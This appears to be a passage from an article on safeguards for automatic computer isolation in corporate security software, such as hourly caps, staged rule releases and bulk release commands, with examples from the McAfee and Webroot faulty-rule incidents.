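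A company can cap the number of computers that a rule isolates automatically. For example, a company with 2,000 computers that normally sees two isolations a day could let any one rule isolate ten machines an hour and make the rest wait for a person. If the rule is faulty, ten people instead of 2,000 lose an hour. The exemption settings that Microsoft describes include no such cap, though Enriquez's paper calls for "system-level constraints", which could include one.

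Real ransomware may infect hundreds of machines in an hour, and a cap would stop the defence at ten. To allow for this, the company could count only machines with no connection to one already isolated. An intruder usually spreads from one machine to another and leaves a trail of connections, while a faulty rule usually flags "infections" on computers that have had no contact with each other. This isn't foolproof, since an intruder who takes over the company's own software distribution can strike everywhere at once. Reaching the cap should always call in a person immediately, because ten unconnected isolations in an hour mean either a serious attack or a broken rule.

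A cap in a central console would not have stopped the McAfee update, because the antivirus program on each computer quarantined the file by itself. A comparable safeguard for such programs is to release new rules in stages, to one computer in a hundred first and to the others some hours later. Microsoft says it runs new attack-disruption detectors in audit mode and then releases them gradually. The delay leaves most customers without the newest rule for a few hours, which matters during an outbreak, but a fast release can also do harm. In 2017 a faulty rule from another antivirus company, Webroot, was live for only 13 minutes and disabled Windows computers around the world, according to iTnews' *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware*.

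A company that can isolate 500 machines with one rule needs a single command that releases all 500. When Webroot told its customers to release quarantined files one at a time, a customer who looked after more than 3,000 client sites asked how that was supposed to work. The release command also needs a connection that isolation leaves open. Microsoft's isolated machines keep their link to the security service, so a release can reach them. A company should test its release command on a few dozen machines before it turns on the automatic rule.
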